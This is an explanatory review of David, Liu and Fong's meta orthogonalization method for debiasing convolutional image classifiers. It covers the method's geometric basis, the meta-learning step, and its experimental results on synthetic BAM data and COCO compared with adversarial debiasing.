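# Debiasing image classifiers by meta orthogonalization (David, Liu and Fong, 2020)

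## What problem did the paper address, and what did it build on?

Meta orthogonalization is a method for training image classifiers so that a personal characteristic, such as gender, has less influence on their decisions. It applies to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image through a stack of layers, each applying learned filters to the output of the layer before. The numbers a layer outputs for an image, called its activations, form a vector, which is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. Researchers can often find a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept. For example, images of ovens lie further along the oven direction than images without ovens. The method pushes the direction for each class towards a right angle with the direction for gender, in the hope that gender will then have less effect on the class scores.

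David, Liu and Fong (2020) proposed the method in *Debiasing Convolutional Neural Networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, a preprint dated 15 November 2020. They presented it on 12 December at *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, a workshop organised by Dieng, Schrouff and colleagues (2020) at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. David was a master's student at the University of Texas at Austin, advised by Liu and Fong (then at Oxford). The Texas record of David's thesis, David (2020), *Debiasing convolutional neural networks via Meta Orthogonalization*, is dated 4 September 2020, and David calls the thesis the "full version" on a personal website. Fong later moved to Princeton University, where her publication page lists the paper as peer-reviewed but non-archival, as is common for workshop papers. She illustrates the idea there with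 the example "orthogonalizing gender and oven concepts".

### Gender as evidence for an oven

If women appeared near ovens more often than men in the training photographs, a CNN can lower its average error by raising the score for "oven" whenever its filters respond to a woman. It will then detect some half-hidden ovens beside women, but it will also report ovens beside women that are not there and miss ovens beside men. Gender here is a protected attribute, a property that should not influence the classifier's decision. Its link with ovens is a spurious correlation, a regularity that helps prediction on data like the training data but has nothing to do with what makes an object an oven.

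COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs with labels for the objects in them, contains this pattern. Wang and Russakovsky observed in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) that it shows about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men account for roughly 71% of the whole set but only 56% of the oven images, so ovens are associated with women relative to that overall share. A model trained on these photographs strengthened the association. Among the images where it predicted an oven, the share it labelled male was 10 percentage points below the true share of men in oven images. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), which produced the model, reports a similar effect for knives, forks and spoons.

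That model predicted the person's gender as well as the objects, so the oven figure mixes two possible errors. A woman in the picture may raise the score for "oven", or an oven may raise the score for "woman". Wang and Russakovsky separated the two errors for keyboards, which the model had associated with men more strongly than the data did. The model predicted too few keyboards in images of men and too many men in images of keyboards, so the error came mostly from the gender predictor. They also reduced the average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001 by adjusting the cut-off at which the model predicts "man". David and colleagues address only the first kind of error, since their classifiers predict scenes or objects, not gender. Their argument doesn't depend on the amplification figures either, because a classifier can rely on gender, and miss more ovens beside men, without exaggerating the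 overall statistics.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that models amplified the association between objects and gender about as much as before, even when the training photographs were balanced so that each object appeared as often with men as with women. Their explanation is that one cannot directly balance features that nobody has labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children, who are not labelled, often appear in the cooking pictures. A model can then learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking, and if children appear with women more often across the dataset, it will predict cooking too often for women. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Fong and others later found traces of gender in a person's pose and position, in most of the objects nearby, and even in an image's average colour. Resampling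 can hardly remove all of these cues, so one alternative is to reduce bias inside the network.

### Concepts as directions in a network

Changing how a network represents gender in its activations requires a way to locate gender among them. David and colleagues took theirs from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and in particular from earlier work by Fong. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) asked whether single filters stand for single concepts or whether a concept is spread over many filters. They froze the weights of a trained network, mainly AlexNet, an early and much-studied image classifier. They then ran it on BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and recorded the activations. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter, and the list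 of these weights is called the concept vector.

They learned such vectors on two tasks. In segmentation, the weights have to mark which pixels belong to the concept, and the inputs are simple on-off signals: a filter counts as "on" at a given position only if its activation is among the top 0.5% of all its activations. In classification, the weights have to tell whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The formula is

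f(x) = σ( b + Σₖ wₖ aₖ(x) )

where x is the image, aₖ(x) is the activation of filter k averaged over all positions in the layer, wₖ is the weight for that filter and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is ordinary logistic regression with activations as inputs. The vector w points towards images that contain the concept, because a step along w raises the predicted probability faster than an equal step in any other direction.

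Learned combinations of filters usually matched or beat the best single filter. In segmentation, they did so for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first convolutional layer, falling steadily to 75.7% in the fifth and last. In classification, the share stayed between 85.0% and 90.2% across layers. The failures mostly involved concepts with few training images or very small objects. Anyone who wants to change how a CNN represents gender therefore has reason to look for a direction across many filters rather than a single "gender filter".

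Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted concept vectors. When they added "blue" to "grass" and subtracted "green", the nearest concept was "sky". David and colleagues based their proposal partly on this kind of result. Word vectors allow similar arithmetic, and researchers had already worked out how to remove gender from them, so perhaps the same could work for image concepts.

The same arithmetic may well work with the vectors used in the 2020 method, but the "sky" example does not show that it does. Fong and Vedaldi measured how close two vectors were by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). The cosine between the computed vector and "sky" was only 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees, while the cosine between "dog" and "cat" was 0.81. They also used segmentation vectors from AlexNet, whereas the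 2020 method uses classification-style vectors, learned from activations summed over positions, in a ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Even within AlexNet, the two kinds of vector behave differently. The nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" among the segmentation vectors and "muzzle" among the classification vectors, so segmentation vectors seem to group similar things, while classification vectors seem to group things that occur together.

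### Removing gender from word vectors

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of often a few hundred numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Differences between vectors reflect relations between words, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in an embedding trained on Google News, "man" minus "woman" was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They used the embedding to generate 150 analogies to the pair she–he and showed each to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them.

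Their remedy treats gender as a direction. They took ten pairs such as she–he and daughter–son, computed the difference within each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation in those differences. Call it g, a vector of length 1. For every word that ought to be neutral, they subtract the part of its vector that lies along g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

and rescale the result to length 1. The new vector is exactly orthogonal to g, so "nurse" no longer leans towards either end of the gender direction. Words with gender in their definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component. All of this happens after training, as a correction to a finished product.

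Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, made the same demand part of a training objective. They trained an autoencoder, a network that re-encodes each word vector and must then reconstruct the original from the new code, and they added the penalty

L = Σ (v · w)²

where v is the gender direction, w is the new code for a word, and the sum runs over neutral and stereotyped words. The penalty is zero when every such word is orthogonal to v, and it grows with overlap in either direction. Other terms in the objective reward accurate reconstruction and preserve the gender of words that properly have one. Orthogonality thus competes with other goals, and training approaches it by degrees, where Bolukbasi and colleagues impose it outright. Kaneko and Bollegala still start from finished word vectors, however; the only thing they train is the re-encoding.

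David and colleagues followed this second approach, arguing that removing a component afterwards can reduce performance on later tasks. Kaneko and Bollegala's own figures give little support to that argument. On a standard set of word analogies, the original embedding solved 70.3%, the version with Bolukbasi's correction 70.7%, and their own version 69.9%. The concern is more plausible for a CNN, because its later layers have adapted to activations that include a gender component and could perform worse without it.

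The workshop poster by David and colleagues compares the class "oven" to a neutral word such as "nurse", and the difference between the concept vectors for the two genders to g. Changing the vectors in a word embedding changes the embedding itself, but researchers normally fit concept vectors after training a CNN, and changing those vectors leaves the CNN as it was. The method therefore needed the meta-step to make the penalty affect the network.

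Researchers have since applied the kind of subtraction Bolukbasi and colleagues used to vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared space. *WRING Out The Bias* (2026) reports that this works against the bias it targets but can strengthen biased shortcuts through concepts that nobody checked.

### The adversarial alternative

When David and colleagues wrote, much of the work on fairness in neural networks relied on adversarial debiasing. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give it a general form. Two networks train together. The predictor learns the task, for instance whether a photograph contains an oven. The adversary receives the predictor's output and tries to work out the protected attribute from it. In the barest version, the two play a game over a single quantity:

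min over W, max over U:  L_P(W) − α L_A(W, U)

Here W and U are the weights of the predictor and the adversary, L_P and L_A are their errors, and α sets how much weight the predictor's training places on raising L_A relative to lowering L_P. Training adjusts U to reduce L_A, and adjusts W to reduce L_P and increase L_A. Zhang and colleagues also remove from each predictor update any part that would help the adversary. If the best possible adversary can do no better than guess from the overall proportions of the two groups, the predictor's output carries no information about the attribute.

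They illustrate the effect with a toy problem. The predictor receives the protected attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that tends to be higher when r is 1. Ordinary training gives both inputs a weight of about 0.7. Training with an adversary changes the weights to 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r, so the predictor uses r to cancel r's effect on u. Deleting r from the inputs would have left that effect in u, much as balancing the labels leaves the unlabelled children in the kitchen images.

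Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor meets the chosen definition of fairness if both networks converge and the adversary is strong enough. But they concede that the proof relies on assumptions most neural networks do not satisfy, and that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory or in practice. Even when the adversary fails to predict the protected attribute, the representations may still contain it. Kaneko and Bollegala describe work by Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg in which the adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations still recovered the attribute with substantial accuracy.

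David and colleagues looked for an alternative to adversarial training because, they write, its min-max game needs careful tuning and versions that include an autoencoder need additional networks. They asked whether the geometry that had worked for word embeddings could debias image classifiers without an adversary, and took adversarial models, including those of Wang and colleagues, as the standard to match. An orthogonality penalty is appealing because all the terms are minimised together, with no opposing network to keep in balance. David and colleagues acknowledge that it is a weaker constraint, since an adversary penalises any trace of gender that it can learn to detect, while the penalty concerns only the angle between each class vector and one gender direction. The penalty also still needed tuning, and they could not find settings that worked in every one of their synthetic experiments.

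## How does meta orthogonalization work?

Meta orthogonalization adds its orthogonality penalty to the ordinary training of a CNN. The penalty only helps if it changes the CNN's weights, and the most obvious version does not. The "meta" refers to a step that solves this problem, borrowed from meta-learning, the study of how to train networks to learn new tasks quickly.

### The bias direction and projection bias

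David and colleagues learn their concept vectors at one layer of the CNN, with the same kind of linear classifier as Fong and Vedaldi. Write z for the layer's activations, summed over positions so that each filter contributes one number, β_c for the vector of a concept c, and b_c for the constant that goes with it. Every class has one concept vector, and the protected attribute has two, one for each of its values. The difference between those two is the bias direction:

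ν = β₊ − β₋

For gender, β₊ might detect women and β₋ men, so that ν corresponds to "she" minus "he" in a word embedding. The definition requires an attribute with exactly two values, and David and colleagues acknowledge that two labels may not represent gender, race or sexuality well. In both of their datasets, every image has one value or the other, so reversing the signs of a good detector for one value gives a good detector for the other. Therefore, ν should point in nearly the same direction as β₊ alone.

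The projection bias of a class is the cosine of the angle between its concept vector and ν:

ω(c) = (β_c · ν) / (‖β_c‖ ‖ν‖)

A step along the oven direction also moves the activations towards "woman" if ω is positive for ovens, and towards "man" if it is negative. Kaneko and Bollegala penalised the plain inner product, which also shrinks when the vectors get shorter. Dividing by the lengths makes the penalty depend only on the angle between the vectors.

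### Three losses

The full objective has three terms:

L_class(θ) + Σ_c L_concept(c, β) + γ L_debias

Here θ stands for the CNN's weights and β for the concept vectors. The classification loss, L_class, is the usual error on the CNN's task, such as naming the scene in a photograph.

The concept loss measures how badly the linear classifiers detect their concepts. For one image it is the log-loss

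L_concept = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],  with p = σ(β_c · z + b_c)

where y is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. David and colleagues fit these classifiers during training instead of afterwards, because the activations keep changing and old concept vectors would soon be out of date. The concept vectors have their own optimiser, so this loss appears to train them and leave the CNN alone.

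The debiasing loss is the sum of the squared projection biases:

L_debias = Σ_c ω(c)²

The number γ sets how much this term counts relative to the other two.

### Why the obvious penalty fails

David and colleagues first planned to add L_debias in this form, but it would not have changed the CNN. The formula for ω contains only β_c and ν, which are separate from the network's parameters. Training could bring the penalty to zero by rotating the concept vectors without changing any filter or class score. The rotation would only make the oven vector worse at detecting ovens.

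Kaneko and Bollegala did not have this problem, because they penalised the outputs of the very encoder they were training.

### The meta-step

Concept vectors do depend on the CNN, but only through the way they learn. Each step of gradient descent replaces β_c with

β_c′ = β_c − α ∇L_concept

where α is the learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to β_c. For the log-loss on a single image, that gradient is (p − y) z, so

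β_c′ = β_c + α (y − p) z

The update adds a little of the image's activation vector z to the concept vector if the image contains the concept, and subtracts a little if it doesn't. The further p is from the right answer, the larger the share of z it uses. Since z comes out of the CNN, β_c′ depends on θ, although β_c does not.

David and colleagues therefore compute the penalty on the updated vectors:

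L_debias(β′) = Σ_c [ (β_c′ · ν) / (‖β_c′‖ ‖ν‖) ]²

The gradient of this loss with respect to θ measures how a small change in the CNN's weights would alter the angle between the class vector and the bias direction one step later. Training can then adjust the filters so that the next update turns the class vector towards a right angle with the bias direction. The formula applies this look-ahead step only to the class vectors and keeps ν fixed.

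In this example with invented numbers, a layer has two activations, and the second carries gender. The bias direction is (0, 1), the oven vector is (1, 0.5), the constant is zero and α is 0.05. The squared cosine between the bias direction and the oven vector starts at 0.200. The table shows its value after one update on a single image.

| Image | Activations z | Probability p | Updated oven vector | Squared cosine |
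|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven, gender active | (1, 1) | 0.818 | (1.009, 0.509) | 0.203 |
| Oven, gender inactive | (1, 0) | 0.731 | (1.013, 0.500) | 0.196 |
| No oven, gender active | (0, 1) | 0.622 | (1.000, 0.469) | 0.180 |
| No oven, gender inactive | (0, 0) | 0.500 | (1.000, 0.500) | 0.200 |

For images of ovens, the penalty is lower when the gender activation is absent, so the loss favours filters that respond less to gender. For images without ovens, it favours filters that respond more to gender, because a negative example subtracts its activations from the oven vector. Over a whole dataset, the two effects should make images with and without ovens more alike in their gender activations, which makes gender less useful to the oven classifier. If the oven vector leaned towards the other gender, both effects would be reversed.

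An oven image's effect on the penalty depends on the mix of its activations. An activation vector that pointed exactly along the oven vector would lengthen that vector without changing its direction. The CNN can therefore lower the penalty by weakening the gender activation in oven images or strengthening the activation that responds to the oven.

The changes in the table are small because α multiplies each of them. They also shrink as the concept classifier improves. When p is close to y, the image barely moves the concept vector, so the penalty has little influence on how the CNN processes that image. Most of the value of L_debias at each step comes from β_c, which the CNN cannot change within that step. If the method works, it does so through small changes that accumulate over many batches. In each batch, the penalty shifts the activations slightly, and the concept loss then refits the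 vectors to them.

### Where the step came from

David and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the idea. In one, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) want networks that can learn a new task from a few examples. They take a trial gradient step on a task, measure the error after that step, and adjust the starting weights to reduce that error. This requires "a gradient through a gradient", because the trial step itself contains a gradient.

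Meta orthogonalization borrows only the 2017 method's idea of computing a loss one step ahead, and has no new tasks to prepare for. The concept vectors take the trial step and the CNN receives the final correction, whereas the 2017 method uses the same weights for both. Finn and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation because it leaves out the second derivatives. Meta orthogonalization needs those derivatives, because θ affects β_c′ only through the gradient of the concept loss.

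The other antecedent is *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), which studied saliency maps. These highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. A good map for a class absent from the image should look like noise, but several methods produced strongly correlated maps for the most and least likely classes. Taking one small training step towards the class being mapped before computing the map weakened the correlation for nearly all methods. David and colleagues use this step to change a network during training rather than to explain a finished one.

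*Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) sets out the conditions under which this kind of calculation works. The final loss and the optimiser's update rule must both be differentiable, and the gradient in the inner step must depend smoothly on whatever is being adjusted. The meta-step meets these conditions, at least wherever the CNN is differentiable, because the squared cosine and plain gradient descent are smooth, and (p − y) z depends on θ through z. The public code for the method, *MetaOrthogonalization* (David, Liu and Fong, 2020), uses *higher*, the software library that Grefenstette and colleagues built for such calculations.

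David and colleagues' framework allows any number of inner steps, and they use one. One step takes little compute, but it captures only the immediate effect of the CNN on each concept vector. A vector fitted from scratch to the new activations might be different. For evaluation, they therefore discard the concept vectors from training and fit new ones. This check is also important because the objective, as they write it, minimises over β as well as θ, so the training vectors could look orthogonal simply because the penalty had rotated them.

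### Training settings and the choice of layer

David and colleagues describe the full training procedure in a supplement. They start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their synthetic dataset, a truck or a zebra pasted into a picture of a scene stands in for gender. They fine-tune the network on these images in the ordinary way for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then add the debiasing loss and train the concept vectors alongside the CNN for 20 more epochs.

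The CNN learns at a rate of 0.01 with momentum, a common technique that mixes earlier gradients into each update. The concept vectors learn at a rate of 0.05 without momentum, which keeps the update in the simple form above. Both train on the same batches of 64 images. For each concept, David and colleagues draw a subset of the batch in which half the images contain the concept and half do not. Without this balancing, a class vector would train on about nine negative examples for every positive one, because the synthetic data has ten scene classes. With it, each update uses only roughly a dozen images.

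For COCO, David and colleagues lowered the CNN's learning rate to 0.001 and the batch size to 32, and ran the debiasing phase for 30 epochs. The task is 79 yes-or-no predictions, one per object, and they weighted the classification loss to account for rare objects. Many batches of 32 will contain no examples of the rarest objects, and David and colleagues do not describe how the balanced sampling handles this.

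The weight γ varied most, from 1,000 on the synthetic data to 100,000 on COCO. On a version of COCO balanced between men and women, it was 5,000 for the first two epochs, 10,000 for the next two and 30,000 for the rest. Such large values make sense because the penalty acts only weakly on the CNN. Since α scales that effect, a smaller α would call for a larger γ. Kaneko and Bollegala, whose penalty acted directly on the encoder, gave it a weight of only 0.0001 against 1 for reconstruction, though the two losses have different scales, so the comparison is rough.

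γ differs a hundredfold between two datasets, so a user with a third dataset would have to search for a suitable value. This suggests that David and colleagues replaced tuning an adversary with tuning γ, α and the layer.

David, Liu and Fong chose the layer by experiment. They fine-tuned networks on synthetic data with different shares of trucks among the pictures of bowling alleys, then compared layers by sensitivity bias, a measure that replaces the concept vector in ω with the gradient of the class score. Sensitivity bias varied most at layer3, the third of ResNet-50's four main blocks, which they took to be where the imbalance had the most effect. The criterion is reasonable, but the evidence comes from one class in one artificial dataset, and they used the same layer for COCO without reporting a similar comparison there. Fong's page at Princeton University gives conv5, another name for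 the fourth block, as an example of where the method could apply, but the experiments all used layer3.

### Separating gender instead of erasing it

Although meta orthogonalization is framed geometrically, it has several things in common with the adversarial debiasing used by Wang and colleagues. Both methods attach an extra classifier to the activations inside a ResNet-50, need gender labels for the training images, and begin with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues call their extra classifier a critic, and they train it before adding the adversarial term because an untrained critic wouldn't provide a useful training signal.

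Adversarial training aims to remove gender information from the network, while meta orthogonalization needs gender classifiers that work, since ν would be meaningless without them. Suppose one activation responds only to ovens and another only to women. The oven vector is then (1, 0), the bias direction is (0, 1), and the penalty is zero. An adversary could immediately predict gender from the second activation, so training with the adversarial loss would keep changing the network until that activation no longer carried gender information.

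David and colleagues describe the method as disentangling gender from the task while keeping information about both. It could preserve features that an adversary would damage. When Wang and colleagues applied their adversary to the image itself, it learned to hide faces in some pictures, clothing in others and sometimes the whole person. A classifier that has to recognise ties or handbags might need some of those hidden parts.

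The layer3 activations still contain gender information, so the rest of the network can use it. These activations depend only on the weights up to layer3, so the penalty doesn't directly update the weights in layer4 or the final classifier. Those weights are trained only on the classification loss, which can still be lowered by using gender whenever it helps predict the label.

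## Did it reduce bias in the experiments?

The penalty doesn't stop later layers from using gender, so experiments are needed to find out whether the whole classifier becomes less biased. David and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and adversarial debiasing, first on a synthetic dataset and then on COCO. On the synthetic data, their method did about as well as adversarial debiasing under mild bias and failed under some of the strongest biases. On COCO, it brought average projection bias to almost exactly zero, but there is only weak evidence that the classifier's decisions became fairer.

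### Measuring bias in the outputs

Projection bias is a poor test on its own, because the method trains the network to lower it. David and colleagues therefore report three other measures. Opportunity discrepancy is the gap between the two attribute groups in how often the network recognises a class that is present:

|P(ŷ = c | A = 0, y = c) − P(ŷ = c | A = 1, y = c)|

Here y is the true class, ŷ is the predicted class and A is the protected attribute. If a network finds 80% of the ovens in pictures of women and 70% of those in pictures of men, the discrepancy for ovens is 0.10. The ideal value is zero. For object detection, the measure includes missed ovens but leaves out false detections. Because the discrepancy is an absolute value, chance differences between the groups don't cancel out in the average over classes. Even an unbiased network would score a little above zero, especially on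 objects with few test images.

Model leakage, a measure from Wang and colleagues, is the percentage of cases in which a separate classifier, called an attacker, correctly guesses gender from the network's outputs. The attacker is trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so 50% is no better than chance. A weak attacker can miss gender information in the outputs, so the measured leakage is a lower bound.

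Even the correct object labels in COCO let an attacker guess gender correctly 67.72% of the time, because men and women appear with different objects, so 50% is not a realistic target. When Wang and colleagues added random errors to those labels until they were only as accurate as an ordinary network, leakage fell to 60.53%. The ordinary network leaked 70.46%, and they count the difference of about ten points as bias that the network added.

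Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, prefer this measure to accuracy gaps because it reflects what a model learns rather than how often it is correct. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, object that the result depends heavily on the choice of attacker. That effect looks modest on COCO, where Wang and colleagues' estimates stayed between 68.5% and 71.0% when they varied the attacker's size and training data.

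Sensitivity bias, which was the basis for choosing layer3, is the cosine between the bias direction and the gradient of a class score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The ideal value is zero. If the bias direction points towards "woman", a positive value for ovens means that a small step towards "woman" raises the oven score. Unlike projection bias, this measure accounts for the layers after layer3. But small values are hard to interpret, because layer3 has 1,024 filters and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

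Leakage and sensitivity can rank networks differently. Tokas and colleagues ranked nine networks by how strongly a gender concept influenced their predictions of what people in photographs were doing. The network with the second-highest sensitivity added the second-lowest amount of leakage.

### Trucks and zebras

To control the amount of bias, David and colleagues used a dataset called BAM. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced it to test explanations of what networks respond to. Each image combines one of ten kinds of object, cut out of COCO, with one of ten kinds of scene, such as a bedroom or a bowling alley. The object is between a third and a half the size of the scene and appears at a random position. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object. BAM has no labels for personal characteristics.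 The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists no sensitive features for it and cites David and colleagues' paper for its use in fairness research.

David and colleagues kept only the images with trucks or zebras, their stand-ins for gender, and trained the network to name the scene. In most classes, half the training images contained a truck and the other half contained a zebra. The remaining 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 classes were biased, with the share of trucks varying from 0 to 1.

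When bowling alleys are the only biased class, ordinary training gives the lowest discrepancy and leakage if trucks and zebras are equally common in them. Both measures rise sharply as the mix approaches all trucks or all zebras. The two debiasing methods keep both measures close to their values for balanced data. Meta orthogonalization has slightly lower discrepancy than adversarial debiasing at most truck shares below 1, but adversarial debiasing has lower leakage at every share.

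The three networks differ much more in projection bias. Under ordinary training, the projection bias of bowling alleys changes roughly linearly with the truck share. Adversarial debiasing hardly alters this bias, while meta orthogonalization keeps it near zero. A network can therefore become less biased on the other measures without its concept vectors becoming orthogonal. Sensitivity bias is small for all three networks and smallest for meta orthogonalization.

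The accuracy results are less favourable. With ordinary training, accuracy falls from 0.9263 with an even mix to 0.9173 when every bowling alley in the training set has a truck. This drop suggests that the test images include combinations that were rare or absent in training, such as zebras in bowling alleys. A network that ignored the pasted object should avoid the drop, but meta orthogonalization scored 0.9017, and it beat ordinary training in only one of the 25 settings in the paper's supplement. Some of the reduction in discrepancy may therefore come from recognising fewer of the favoured images rather than more of the others. The paper reports only the gap between the groups, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

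### Failure under strong bias

The results with three biased classes are much the same as with one. With five or seven, meta orthogonalization reduces the discrepancy little or not at all at the extreme truck shares. Adversarial debiasing is similarly limited, but it still works well at a share of 1.0. With seven biased classes, meta orthogonalization also increases the discrepancy in the three evenly mixed classes.

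The table shows accuracy at a truck share of 1.0. The second column shows how much information the pasted object carries about the class. These values were calculated for this report, not taken from the paper, and assume that all classes are the same size.

| Biased classes | Information (bits) | Ordinary training | Adversarial debiasing | Meta orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.9173 | 0.8993 | 0.9017 |
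| 3 | 0.23 | 0.8960 | 0.8803 | 0.8823 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.8580 | 0.8740 | 0.8473 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.8563 | 0.8530 | 0.7220 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9040 | 0.9073 | 0.9013 |

With seven biased classes, meta orthogonalization is less accurate than ordinary training. At a share of 0, where those classes contain only zebras, its accuracy is 0.7787, against 0.8823 for ordinary training and 0.8460 for adversarial debiasing. The gap almost disappears under milder bias. At a share of 0.75, meta orthogonalization scores 0.9100 and ordinary training 0.9160.

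The information figures measure how much seeing a truck or a zebra helps, on average, in guessing the scene. They equal the uncertainty about the object across the whole dataset, minus the uncertainty that remains once the scene is known. For k biased classes at a share of 1.0,

I = h(0.5 + 0.05k) − (1 − k/10),  with h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

With seven biased classes, trucks appear in 85% of all images, so the uncertainty about the object is h(0.85), or 0.61 bits. The scene determines the object in the seven biased classes but leaves an even chance of a truck in the other three, so the average uncertainty once the scene is known is 0.30 bits. Knowing the scene therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.31 bits.

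Ordinary training is least accurate when the object carries the most information about the scene, and its accuracy recovers when that information falls to zero. It is zero with ten biased classes because every scene then has the same mix of objects. David and colleagues call this case trivial for the same reason. They also noticed that leakage in the classes outside the biased set peaked with five biased classes, and guessed that some measure of entropy, or uncertainty, might explain it. The calculation fits that guess and the method's success under milder bias, since at a share of 0.75 the object carries only about 0.05 bits with five biased classes and 0.04 with seven.

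Yang and Kim had seen a related effect when they pasted dogs into BAM scenes. When only bamboo forests had dogs in training, removing the dogs from the test images reduced accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When seven of the ten classes had dogs in training, removing them made almost no difference.

Other debiasing methods also struggle with strong bias. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, tested six, though not this one, on predicting blond hair in photographs of faces. As they removed blond men and women without blond hair from the training data, the methods' advantage over ordinary training shrank and then vanished. They also prove a limit:

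I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A)

The left side is the information that the network's features Z carry about the class Y. It cannot exceed the information they carry about the protected attribute A plus H(Y | A), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the attribute is known. If the attribute fully determines the class, removing all information about the attribute from the features also removes all information about the class.

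That limit does not force the failures on BAM. Identifying one of ten equally common scenes takes 3.32 bits, and the object supplies only 0.31 bits when five or seven classes are biased. A network could ignore the trucks and zebras and still recognise the scene from the rest of the picture.

The calculation also doesn't explain why seven biased classes are so much worse than five, since the information is the same. The bias direction may be part of the problem. With seven biased classes and a truck share of 1.0, zebras appear in just 15% of training images, all from three kinds of scene. A classifier trained to detect zebras could partly learn to detect those scenes instead. The penalty would then push the network to discard information it needs for the task. With five biased classes, zebras appear in 25% of images and in five kinds of scene, so this confusion should be less severe. David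 and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor tuning.

### Gender in COCO

For COCO, David and colleagues used gender labels that Wang and colleagues had derived from the captions. The training set has 16,225 images of men and 6,601 of women. The comparison includes two of Wang and colleagues' adversarial models. One hides parts of the image before classification, and the other removes gender from the activations in the last convolutional block.

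| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial, image | Adversarial, last block | Meta orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity discrepancy | 0.1314 ± 0.0217 | 0.1400 ± 0.0200 | – | 0.1245 ± 0.0189 |
| Model leakage (%) | 70.46 | 68.49 | 64.92 | 61.07 |
| Projection bias | −0.4086 | −0.4225 | – | 0.0003 |
| Sensitivity bias | 0.0172 | 0.0165 | – | 0.0066 |
| Mean average precision | 54.05 | 53.25 | – | 53.53 |

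Mean average precision measures how well the network detects each object while avoiding false reports, averaged over objects. The method lowers it by about half a point, so the classifier stays nearly as useful as before.

The improvement in discrepancy is only 0.0069, about a third of the standard error. Both networks were evaluated on the same 79 objects, so comparing them object by object might show a small, consistent gain, but David and colleagues report only averages. They express surprise that the adversarial model working on images made discrepancy worse, but that change is also well within the error and may be due to chance.

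Leakage fell much further, to 61.07%. That is close to the 60.53% that Wang and colleagues measured for labels with random errors, and below the 64.00% they measured after covering every person with a black box. However, David and colleagues copied the other three leakage figures in the table from the 2019 paper instead of measuring them again, so the table compares networks from different experiments.

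Differences between the two set-ups can affect the results. David and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 53.25 when they re-evaluated the adversarial model that works on images, below the 56.14 that Wang and colleagues had reported. They suggest that their script handled objects missing from the validation set differently. But they also tuned the attacker's learning rate to extract as much gender information as possible from their own network, which should make its leakage look worse. The nine-point improvement may well be real, but confirming it would require testing all the networks with the same attacker.

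Projection bias shrank from −0.4086 to 0.0003, and this result holds for concept vectors newly fitted after training. It is less clear what the original value meant. Its standard deviation across objects was only 0.0243, so nearly all the concept vectors made about the same angle with the bias direction, even though objects differ in how often they appear with men and women. The measure may have reflected something common to all the vectors rather than each object's own association with gender. Sensitivity bias also fell, but it was already smaller than is typical for two random directions.

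### Results on gender-balanced COCO

The supplement reports a second test on the version of COCO that Wang and colleagues had balanced by gender. This version is much smaller, with 3,078 images each of men and women. Tokas and colleagues later built a balanced set of the same size, which covered only 12 kinds of object.

Leakage here was higher with the method (70.31%) than with ordinary training (63.22%) or adversarial debiasing (54.91%). Discrepancy fell from 0.145 to 0.133, a change that was again within the standard error of 0.022. Average projection bias was already close to zero at 0.014, and the method slightly overshot zero, to −0.019.

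David and colleagues copied the two comparison figures for leakage here too, and with their tuned attacker, leakage from an ordinary network might have been higher than 63.22%. That would not explain why their own method's leakage was nine points higher here than on the unbalanced data, where they also tuned the attacker. The smaller training set and the weaker penalty may have contributed.

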